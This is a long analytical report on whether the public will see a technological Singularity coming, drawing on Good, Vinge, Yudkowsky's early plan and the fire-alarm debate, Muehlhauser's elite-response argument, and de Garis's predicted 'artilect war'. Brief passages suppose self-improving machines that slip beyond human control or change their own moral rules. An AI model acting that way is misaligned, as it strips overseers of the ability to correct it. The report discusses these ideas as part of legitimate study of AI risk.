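# Whether the public will see a technological Singularity coming, and how it might react

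## What the question is

The technological Singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which events are hard to predict. A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. Since the 1990s, people who expect these things have disagreed about whether the public would see them coming and how it would react if it did.

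A simple calculation shows why some of them expect the rise to be fast. Suppose a group of AI systems takes twelve months to design its successor, the successor takes six months to design the next one, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then fits inside twenty-four months, however many generations it has. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals might instead run to twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven. The systems would still improve themselves, but without an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement produces one only if the systems' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

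The argument goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition he added almost in passing. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He had already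 presented the material in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, so experts have been presenting the idea to audiences for more than sixty years.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the word "Singularity" to this idea. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first attempt in print was a column in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (In October 2026 that window has about four years left.)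 He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, but also that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Whichever came first, he expected the new minds to create still greater ones on a shorter time scale. Vinge thought that Good had described this runaway correctly but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

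Some researchers, including the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, doubt that any of this will happen. *IEEE Spectrum* printed his *Singular Simplicity* (2008) under a line that calls the story of the Singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Vinge also took the possibility of failure seriously. His *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software, big automation projects collapse, and demand for better chips disappears because no one can use them. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, splits the claim into three steps: computers reach human-level intelligence within a century; if they do, they rapidly raise their own intelligence far beyond it; and if that happens, it transforms the world past recognition. Nielsen gave each step the range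 of probabilities that he thought a reasonable person could defend (0.1 to 0.9 for the first two, 0.2 to 0.9 for the third) and multiplied them, getting a range from 0.2% to just over 70%.

That is a wide range, and opinion polls cannot narrow it, because they measure whether people believe there will be an intelligence explosion, not whether there will be one. People can fear something that never happens or ignore something that does. The rest of the question concerns the public.

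### How Vinge expected the approach to look

In his 1993 paper, Vinge described how the approach of the Singularity would spread through people's view of the world. He thought critics of machine intelligence would get good press for some time, since computers were still much weaker than brains. Then symptoms would appear. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true, and radical ideas would spread faster. He recalled that when he began writing, an idea took decades to seep into the general culture. By 1993 it seemed to take more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Eventually the Singularity would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs till the notion becomes a commonplace".

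He thought the event itself might still come as a great surprise. Whatever set it off would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He pictured them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, later distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might still be arguing about, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. A 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted describes an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world in a matter of hours. In notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) said that the various paths to the Singularity involved hundreds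 of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were part of the enterprise. If he was right, outsiders probably would not recognize what was happening either.

An event can surprise people even when the idea of it is commonplace. Everybody in an earthquake zone has heard of earthquakes, but the next one will still surprise them. During a soft takeoff, people have years to react to things that are actually happening to them, such as losing a job. With a hard takeoff, they can react only to forecasts, because it is too late to react once the takeoff has happened.

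### From hearing to acting

To say that people "widely perceive" a coming Singularity could mean at least five things. They may have heard of it, which is awareness and nothing more. They may think it possible. They may expect it soon, early enough to bear on their own lives or their children's. They may rank it high among their concerns when nobody prompts them, which is what survey researchers mean by salience. Or they may act on it by protesting, boycotting, lobbying or changing a vote, and this last is mobilisation. Each of these is usually harder to reach than the one before, and the losses multiply. Here is an invented population of 1,000 adults:

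| Step | Share of those who reached the previous step | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have heard of the Singularity | 80% | 800 |
| Think it possible | 50% | 400 |
| Expect it within twenty years | 25% | 100 |
| Name it, unprompted, as a main concern | 10% | 10 |
| Have done something about it | 20% | 2 |

A reporter could truthfully write either that four in five of these people know about the Singularity or that one in five hundred has done anything about it.

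This is the same multiplication that Nielsen used, and it has the same weakness. One of his readers objected that anyone can shrink such a product by splitting the chain into more steps and giving each new step a middling probability. Nielsen replied, correctly, that the identity holds however many steps there are. But the reader had a point about how people fill in the numbers, and it applies here too. The percentages in the table illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions. Real estimates can come only from surveys and counts of actual behaviour.

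The chain is also a simplification, because people can skip steps. Someone who thinks the Singularity is nonsense may still campaign against AI because it threatens her job, and her campaign counts as mobilisation. Even a tiny share of the public can be a large number of people. In a country with 250 million adults, two in a thousand is half a million, which would be a large movement by most standards and could well outnumber the people who build AI systems.

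### Two forecasts about the public

The small-awareness view is the forecast that few people will take an intelligence explosion seriously before it happens. Its proponents expect that most people will either never hear of the idea or regard it as science fiction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky based a plan on that expectation between 1999 and 2001.

The protest view is that many people will learn of an intelligence explosion and organise against it, as they did against biotechnology. Its proponents expect the opposition to be large and early enough to hinder developers.

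Both views can be wrong. Most people might learn of the possibility, and many might even believe in it, while almost nobody acts. The small-awareness view would then be wrong about the early steps of the chain, and the protest view about the last one. The opposite could also happen, with most of the public paying no attention while a small number of committed people obtain a ban. Evidence about awareness therefore does not settle whether people will protest, and the number of demonstrators is a poor guide to what the wider public believes.

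The answer affects what people who want the technology have to prepare for. If hardly anyone will notice, they can concentrate on research and do little to persuade the public, and secrecy looks attractive. If many people will object, secrecy looks risky because its discovery might itself set off the protest. A developer who has made no case in public may then also face a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of research or product, usually until someone judges it safe.

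A mass campaign to stop the technology makes sense only if large numbers of people can come to care before the Singularity. If the public will care only afterwards, opponents would do better to spend their time on the few officials and executives who could halt the work, and to start soon.

For those who want regulation, the difficult step is making the issue salient to voters. Legislators may find it easy to ignore an issue that voters recognise when asked about it but never raise themselves. Laws take time to draft and pass, so if voters begin to care only after an accident, legislators will write the rules in a hurry. Under Vinge's hard takeoff, they would not have time to write them at all.

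The public might also react strongly and change nothing. Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. One can check this claim, at least roughly, against what earlier reactions achieved.

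### Earlier technologies as evidence

Since nobody can observe how the public behaves before a Singularity, this report looks at how it behaved when experts foresaw other powerful technologies and warned about them before most people had come across them. Atomic energy, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), genetically modified crops and nanotechnology all fit that description to some degree, as does AI up to late 2026, though that case is still unfolding. For each, the useful facts are what the public knew and when, what set off a reaction (or why none came), how long after the first expert warning it came, and what it did to the technology. The delay is especially important because if reactions usually follow a warning by decades, or come only after a visible product or an accident, a forecast of early protest against an intelligence explosion needs a special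 reason to support it.

The main weakness of the method is its small number of cases. Vinge ran into the same difficulty in 2007 when he asked how civilisations survive their own inventions. He pointed out that a person cannot work out the risks of a diet from his own life, and that his parents' lives may not help much either, but researchers can with a Framingham study (the original has followed thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town for decades to find the causes of heart disease). No such study exists for the long-term survival of humanity, since we have "essentially one experiment to observe". We have slightly more cases of public reactions to technology, but five are too few to support a percentage. They are also not independent, because the people who dealt with a later technology had often watched what happened to an earlier one and adjusted their behaviour.

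Memory makes this worse, because a controversy that produced marches, court cases and books is easier to remember than an ignored warning that left a few journal papers. If experts had raised alarms about fifty technologies and the public had risen against five, someone who remembered those five and only one of the others would conclude that protest follows five in six warnings, when the true figure is one in ten. Anyone who argues from famous protests risks this error, which favours the protest view. Including cases in which a reaction faded or stayed small corrects only part of it, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that experts worried about and the public ignored.

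The choice of precedent also depends on what one wants to learn. Vinge's own favourites were the rise of humankind among the animals and, by 2010, the Cambrian explosion, when many new and complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. He chose them for the size of the change, but neither had a public that could have read about it beforehand. People could read about the twentieth-century technologies in advance, but those are much weaker parallels for the size of the change, since no reactor or modified plant could design a better version of itself. The public also had years to get used to them, and might have far less time with a Singularity.

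## Why few people might notice beforehand

In *The Plan to Singularity*, a web document he revised until April 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how a small group could bring about the Singularity and how it should handle everyone else. The group would write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself until it is far more intelligent. He wanted it ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) would destroy humanity first. Yudkowsky later came to oppose building superintelligence, so the document records an enthusiast's view of the public around 2000 rather than his current view.

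### A plan that needed the public to look away

He thought the easiest and safest path needed rich believers in Silicon Valley, open-source programmers who took seed AI seriously, and chief executives who didn't object to using AI. Supercomputer owners would have to believe in the project or deliberately ignore it when the time came to run the final program. Politicians would not interfere, television would make no fad programmes about the Singularity, and the "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else.

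Yudkowsky asked whether this path was possible and answered, "Probably not." It would work only if hardly anyone outside a technophile minority heard of the Singularity, and if those who did neither believed it nor passed it on. He called that fragile because he thought the idea was so powerful that if his own group did not spread it, someone else would, and everyone would find out eventually. He thought this made it somewhat moot whether it was right to leave "the average guy" out of humanity's victory. He relied on low public awareness for the early years but did not expect it to last.

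He planned the publicity in stages. At first he wanted only recruits, above all funders, writers and programmers of genius. He estimated that he would need at least a thousand actual readers to find one person who would really help, or perhaps a hundred if the readers were already comfortable with radical technology, so he aimed at places like the website Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Once a respectable institute existed, he would start a "Silicon Crusade" to try to win over Silicon Valley through articles in *Wired* and well-known spokesmen. He would address the general public last, and only when he had to or when his side had the resources to win a public row. He saw that waiting for the row to start would give his opponents the initiative. Even so, he thought that if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a matter of public policy, maybe it should.

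Yudkowsky advised writers to limit what they told readers about the Singularity to what those readers could accept. He used a scale of "future shock levels" to measure the most advanced technology a person was comfortable with, and recommended avoiding jumps of more than two levels. An article for ordinary readers could mention AI and nanotechnology but should leave out godlike machines and the feedback by which intelligence produces more intelligence. Readers who wanted more could follow links to pages that described these ideas openly. He ruled out lying, and said that someone who went on to read the whole story should not feel deceived by the first article, but he knew that traditional journalists would consider such omissions a form of lying. People would need to know about the feedback he wanted to leave out to see an intelligence explosion coming.

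He also expected a substantial fraction of the population to react badly, either because the prospect contradicted deeply held moral principles or because their instinctive reactions came from *Star Trek*. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program on computers across the internet, largely because that would be a tempting target for regulation or protest. He considered a complete American ban on AI research unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but expected lesser obstacles such as compulsory disclosure or a ban on government funding. If worse laws passed, he thought the project should fight or evade them. He suggested keeping copies of its work offshore, being ready to move to Australia or even China, and making it possible for anonymous contributors to continue underground with encrypted code.

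After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of this was obsolete because a private research team would now design the seed AI. He gave technical reasons, but a private team also attracts less attention than an open-source movement and a new industry.

Yudkowsky therefore expected both forecasts about the public to come roughly true, with obscurity first and hostility later. But he moved rather quickly from people finding out to people reacting badly. Hearing of the Singularity is only the first step of the chain in the previous section. The better arguments for low awareness concern the later steps, where people who have heard of it might still not believe it, or might not expect it until some distant century.

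### Science fiction and party politics

Jacobson (2025), in *Daniel Jacobson's Shortform*, asked readers of LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed superintelligence, when large numbers of people would realise what it might do. Mitchell Porter replied that this might never happen. He compared superintelligence to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Robert Ettinger was musing about a coming "freezer era" in the 1960s, yet Porter estimated that only a few thousand people take the idea seriously, and it survives mainly as a science-fiction motif. He could imagine superintelligence being ignored in the same way, with headlines about wars, scandals and celebrity deaths until the day it exists.

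Jacobson objected that cryonics hardly affects anyone who does not seek it out, whereas AI will change the lives of people who never asked for it. That seems right. Also, nobody has yet revived a frozen patient, while AI companies sell products that work. Porter's comparison is most plausible for a hard takeoff, where ordinary products might give little hint of what is about to happen.

Science fiction probably affects belief more than awareness. Porter thinks the main pictures available to the public come from *The Terminator*, in which machines are at war with people, and *The Matrix*, in which they imprison people in a dream world. Anyone who knows those films has met the idea of all-powerful machines, but as entertainment. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who testified to the US Congress in 2024 about artificial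 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. She said that people in public and policy conversations often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it as an entirely serious goal.

This kind of disbelief may not last. People who start to take superintelligence seriously will already have a picture of it from films, and in the best-known ones it is the enemy. Films that help keep belief low could therefore make the later reaction angrier, which is roughly what Yudkowsky feared.

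A related argument is that superintelligence doesn't fit existing party divisions. Voters can't tell which party wants an intelligence explosion the way they can tell which wants higher taxes. Porter described the "tech right" around the second Trump administration as the closest thing he had seen to transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits) in power, yet the administration had no position for or against it. In October 2025 he was still waiting for organised mass rejection of AI and could point only to a "micro-trend" of calling robots "clankers". He thought that demagogues of the left or the right could step in, though others might divert the public into demanding a share of the wealth through a basic income.

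This looks like little more than a reason for delay, since either party can take up an issue that neither has claimed. People can also oppose AI over their jobs, and Yudkowsky's list of groups whose reactions mattered included truck drivers who had lost theirs.

### Secret work and sudden success

Developers can also hide their progress from the public by not publishing it, as governments did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War. But Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that even people close to an invention usually fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

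On this account, progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by average knowledge. By the last few months before his reactor ran, Fermi knew it would work. A physicist outside the project probably still thought such a reactor was decades away when Fermi's team was running one in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

Famous inventions, like famous protests, are a biased sample, so Yudkowsky's examples do not show that most inventions come as a surprise. He granted that decades before flight was achieved, people had said it was fifty years away and been right. His examples do show that "I don't see how to do it" is weak evidence about timing, because people say it whether the invention is two years away or fifty. Secrecy hides how far the work has got but not the idea itself, which Good had published by 1965.

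One reader of the essay explained how AI might surprise people even if progress is gradual. Suppose a system needs abilities A, B and C to be fully human-level, and gets them one at a time. By the time C reaches the human level, engineers have been improving A and B for years, so the first system with all three is already far better than people at two of them. Anyone who judges AI by its worst failures will think it is less capable than a human until it is suddenly much more capable. But a machine that is superhuman at A is hard to miss, so whether the public is surprised depends partly on which abilities people look at.

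### Experts who disagree in public

When experts disagree about whether superintelligence is near or a fantasy, everyone else has a respectable reason to ignore it. Fisher and Severini divide the experts into "transformationalists", who think AGI is near and will alter society, and sceptics, who doubt that AI can live up to such expectations. They argue that the two camps disagree less about engineering than about history and philosophy, including whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technology follows over the long run. New test results will not settle those questions quickly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has attributed the difference between the optimists and the pessimists to temperament, and described himself as mildly depressed. Laypeople, who mostly have a poor grasp of how AI works,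 rely on metaphors and on cues from prominent people. When those people disagree, a layperson can follow whichever cue is more comfortable.

Yudkowsky argued that most experts who gave distant dates for AGI had no model behind them. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Within a few months one paper reported up to 70%, which was still below the panellist's threshold but close to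 it for a prediction that was supposed to be safe.

He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave an aggregate answer of 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave 44 years. A reader pointed out that the first group had already given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. That explanation is kinder than Yudkowsky's, but the answers still differ by 77 years on two questions that mean nearly the same thing. Members of the public cannot learn from figures like these whether to expect the Singularity in their lifetimes.

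Disagreement among experts does not always prevent a response, though. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement in which Hinton and many others warned that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the alarm bells were deafening and called for action. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented the statement as the uniform view of experts, which it was not. So a contested warning can reach the highest levels of politics if enough famous people support it, perhaps because politicians do not always notice that experts disagree.

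### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke pour into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors who pretended not to care. According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while groups took more than twenty seconds on average before anyone noticed. After four minutes, 75% of the lone students had reported the smoke, but only 12% of the groups had a member who had reported it. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Only 10% of the students who sat with the actors reported it.

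People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If three people together each behaved the same way, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky attributed this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people appearing calm. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. He thought people leave anyway because the alarm makes it socially safe to go.

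Yudkowsky argued that AI will have no fire alarm, because people can always explain away the signs of progress. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a computer can play chess by methods that do not work for much else. Yudkowsky took the Go victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo more seriously because the program used more general techniques, but he admitted that he did not know whether they meant AGI within ten years, and that anybody could argue they did not. Leading scientists had told the public that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once AI impressed them in conversation as really intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that frontier work always feels difficult to the people paid to do it, and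 that the other two conditions would hold only when AGI was almost finished.

He expected roughly the same uncertainty until very near the end. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) announced the essay and quoted his warning that those who wait would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

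The history of milestones mostly supports Yudkowsky. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, people have at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test (passing for human in conversation), making art and driving cars as signs that AGI would be imminent. AI has now achieved them, but most people haven't concluded that AGI is imminent. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already an AGI or the impression was wrong.

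The psychological evidence is less secure. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual-reality study, cites a review of 105 effects by Fischer and colleagues as evidence that bystanders generally make one another less likely to help. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, an analysis of how witnesses behaved during a police killing, cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, and the presence of others could even make people more likely to step in. Most of this research concerns helping a victim, not escaping a danger to oneself. Still, it suggests that the smoke result depends on the smoke being ambiguous. A serious accident might lack the ambiguity of forecasts about an intelligence explosion.

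The explanation is also uncertain. Latané and Darley themselves preferred the idea that people who see others relaxed fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. If Yudkowsky is right, many people are privately worried about AI but hide it, and an anonymous survey should find more fear than people express in conversation. Under Latané and Darley's explanation, most people are not worried, so a survey would find little fear. The 2026 polls, which a later section covers, can help distinguish between the two explanations.

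### Grace's reply

The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2021) accepted for the sake of argument that people hide their fear, but denied that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed seated even though a real alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace also collected a month of tweets from people who were ignoring alarms in airports, at work and in a hospital.

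The tweets are weak evidence, since people rarely tweet about alarms that everyone obeyed. Her logical argument is stronger. If people sometimes stay put when an alarm rings, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others consider leaving acceptable, so the alarm has not created common knowledge. She thought an alarm might still give a cautious person an excuse to leave that does not depend on her own judgement. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested a simpler explanation, that people respond to alarms because schools drill children to do so.

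Grace described a different way that societies come to take a danger seriously. Evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few brave people raise the problem early despite the embarrassment, which makes it less embarrassing for the next. Being watched slows this process but does not stop it. She gave the example of a population that believes the earth is flat. No single event will remove the embarrassment of saying otherwise, but people can still become much more correct. She was agnostic about whether AI would ever have a fire alarm and thought that people were probably not waiting for one.

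A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond Fire Alarms* replied that she had only shown that alarms are rare. The commenter argued that most dangers lack a way of creating common knowledge because nobody has paid to set one up, and that this could be the problem.

The events of 2023 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Hinton left Google and spoke about his fears, hundreds of others signed a warning, and the head of the United Nations repeated it, all without any proof that AGI was near. Yudkowsky had expected the fear of looking foolish to last almost until the end. He could answer that 2023 was near the end, and nobody can yet rule that out. But a year later, Toner testified that many people in Washington were still not taking AGI seriously. If warnings spread at that pace, they might reach most of the public before a slow takeoff, but probably not before a fast one.

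### Visible signals and the people in charge

The most developed argument against small awareness does not need the public at all. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published it in 2013 as a case for hope that he did not himself endorse. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details either. It runs as follows:

1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, political and business leaders will probably take safety measures. They have acted effectively on asteroids and spend large sums on climate change, and self-interest gives them a stronger motive in the case of AI, which might kill them too. Information is also becoming easier to get.
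2. Visible signals probably will precede it. New ideas often take years of tweaking to work, and performance in vision, speech and games mostly improves along smooth curves. Human-level results on tests should come faster and cover more tasks as AI approaches, and researchers could chart its ability to improve itself.
3. So leaders will probably take safety measures.
4. If they do, things will go well, because leaders can find good advisers by simple rules such as looking for Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help to make later ones safe, and countries can overcome arms races.

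Muehlhauser said that this argument was rough and not logically valid as it stood, and he gave three reasons why it was little comfort. Leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning (he had mentioned the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War). He saw more than a 10% chance that no visible signals would come. He also thought any measures leaders took would probably be insufficient. The 10% is the only number he gave, and it is compatible with signals being likely. His other two reasons concern how leaders respond to warnings.

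Yudkowsky's essay shows a gap between the first two steps. Anyone can see a smooth curve, but it counts as a warning only if people agree on where it leads. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to settle this in advance by naming "canaries", milestones that would be a reason to start worrying once AI reached them. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic answered that canaries help only if they come well before AGI, which other experts doubt they will.

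Muehlhauser then gathered other people's opinions in *Elites and AI*, and warned that the collection was not representative. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected it to become fairly clear some time in advance, perhaps years, that AI able to compete broadly with humans was coming. He expected governments and researchers to turn to safety then, having already practised on easier problems. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought leaders might instead scramble at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Both men could accept that signals will appear, but they differ over how early leaders would act on them. Muehlhauser himself thought leaders would "probably not" manage the arrival of AI well.

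Even if Christiano is right, most of the public might still not notice beforehand, since a minister can act on a briefing that no voter has read. Porter expected a corporate board to approve the training run that produces superintelligence, or a national security committee to forbid such runs. He thought mass opinion would matter only if an extremely successful movement, perhaps progressive or religious, formed against the technology.

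## Why people might protest, and the precedent of machine breaking

Others thought such a movement likely. A superintelligence would affect everyone, so many people would have a reason to object to it, and some of them already belonged to organised causes when the idea began to spread. In *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2004) wrote that many deep ecologists, religious fundamentalists and other "rebels against the future" took the Singularity seriously and were terrified of it. He said they wanted AI, nanotechnology and especially biotechnology controlled, or preferably eliminated, as soon as possible. Yudkowsky expected this kind of hostility and planned around it.

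Some people would have welcomed a public movement. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (May 2006), Bill Hibbard complained that a forthcoming conference on the Singularity had no speaker in favour of government regulation. He added that regulation would be effective only with a widespread public movement behind it, like those for the environment and consumer safety.

### De Garis's war

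The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the protest to end in a world war. He called a machine far more intelligent than people an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, de Garis (1990) thought that people would have to decide between about 2009 and 2039 whether to allow such machines. He compared AI specialists with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they first heard that the uranium atom had been split.

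He worried about a machine that improves itself by making random changes and keeping the ones that work. People would not be intelligent enough to predict what a change would do, so they could never be sure that the machine would still treat them well after the next one. Giving it moral rules at the start would not solve this, because the rules could change too. He used the name "Cosmists" for people who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras" (later "Terrans") for people who would resist them at any cost. He envisaged a bitter conflict between the two "on a planetary and military scale".

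De Garis saw one possible way out: sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there. He thought some Terran politicians would find even that too risky, since the artilects might come back. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), an account of an interview de Garis gave to *Wired*, also describes an escape of this kind.

In *The Artilect War*, a paper for a March 2008 conference in Memphis, de Garis described how the war would come about. Brain scientists would work out how the brain produces intelligence, and companies would use that knowledge to sell household robots that got smarter every year. Their industry would become the largest in the world. Owners would start to wonder whether the robots would overtake them, and a debate previously confined to technologists would reach the general public. Political parties would form around it. As the gap between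 robots and people narrowed, alarm would turn into panic, and some opponents would assassinate the heads of robot companies and set fire to their factories.

No human army could defeat artilects once they existed, so the Terrans would have to strike before then. They would seize the world government and start killing the Cosmists, along with the "Cyborgs", people who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. But the Cosmists would have followed the Terrans' arguments closely and would have weapons of their own.

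De Garis estimated that billions would die. He got this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late twenty-first century. The graph rises from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are a poor basis for predicting the size of a fourth, and the graph cannot show that anyone will start it. He was generally careless with such numbers. The 2008 paper puts political killings in the twentieth century at about 300 million, but his essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, says about 200 million.

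His other evidence came from votes he held at the end of his talks on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. The audience usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, and he concluded that such an even division would make the conflict more bitter. But he also noticed that most people were highly ambivalent, including himself (he was directing a project to build an artificial brain in China at the time). Ambivalent people can split as evenly as two hostile camps, so an even vote doesn't by itself suggest that a civil war is coming.

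In 1990 de Garis thought a ban on artilects would fail because no world state would exist in time to enforce it, and rival armies would keep building artilects for fear of falling behind. By 2008, however, he expected a global government by the middle of the century, and a government powerful enough to hunt down the Cosmists could presumably close their laboratories instead. Cascio's view partly answers this objection. He thought attempts to control powerful technologies drive them underground, into secretive agencies, political movements and corporations. Terrans who believed that might not trust a ban, but their distrust does little to explain why they would kill millions of people.

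### Hughes and the end of the world

James Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also expected violence, but he argued in 2012 that the danger came from rival beliefs about how humanity would end. Many people who expected the Singularity thought it would bring either salvation or extinction. Some Christians who expected the Second Coming had begun to fit transhumanists into prophecy. The retired minister Tom Horn, for example, taught that Satan would use the new technologies to create demonic hybrids of angels and humans. A few secular bioethicists wanted human enhancement declared a crime against humanity, arguing that enhanced people might enslave or slaughter everyone else.

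Hughes cited a 2012 survey in 21 countries in which 14% of respondents, and 22% in the United States, said the world would end in their lifetimes. His argument would apply even if such beliefs were rare, because a small group can do a lot of damage if its members think that ordinary laws have become pointless and that their own actions will decide the fate of the world.

He had a precedent in Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who posted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1996 because he thought technology threatened human nature. He killed three people and injured 23. In 2011 anarchist groups inspired by Kaczynski claimed responsibility for several attacks on laboratories and scientists, and listed the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, among dozens of targets.

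Hughes was puzzled that believers in the Singularity were so peaceful. If they really thought that unchecked AI research would probably kill everyone, he wondered why so few of them had done more than give a couple of dollars to safety research. He thought this was partly because these men had not grown up with guns or served in the military, saw the computer as their tool for changing things, and rarely lived near anyone who agreed with them. He expected violence to come instead from religious and political extremists, who had guns and close-knit groups. He admitted that the far right had so far mostly attacked abortion clinics, Muslims and immigrants, so his expectation that it would turn to transhumanists was a guess.

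### Ten geeks marching

De Garis's war came up in October 2006 on a mailing list about the Singularity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who shared de Garis's enthusiasm for artilects but was more optimistic about the politics, asked whether a massive violent conflict was implausible. Russell Wallace thought a war between people who like chocolate ice cream and people who like strawberry was more likely. He asked when Goertzel had last seen even ten geeks march in formation, let alone the millions that de Garis's war would need.

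Another subscriber answered that there had certainly been violent conflict over technology in the past, and quoted a Wikipedia passage about the Luddites. According to the passage, they met at night on the moors around the industrial towns to practise drill, which involves marching in formation.

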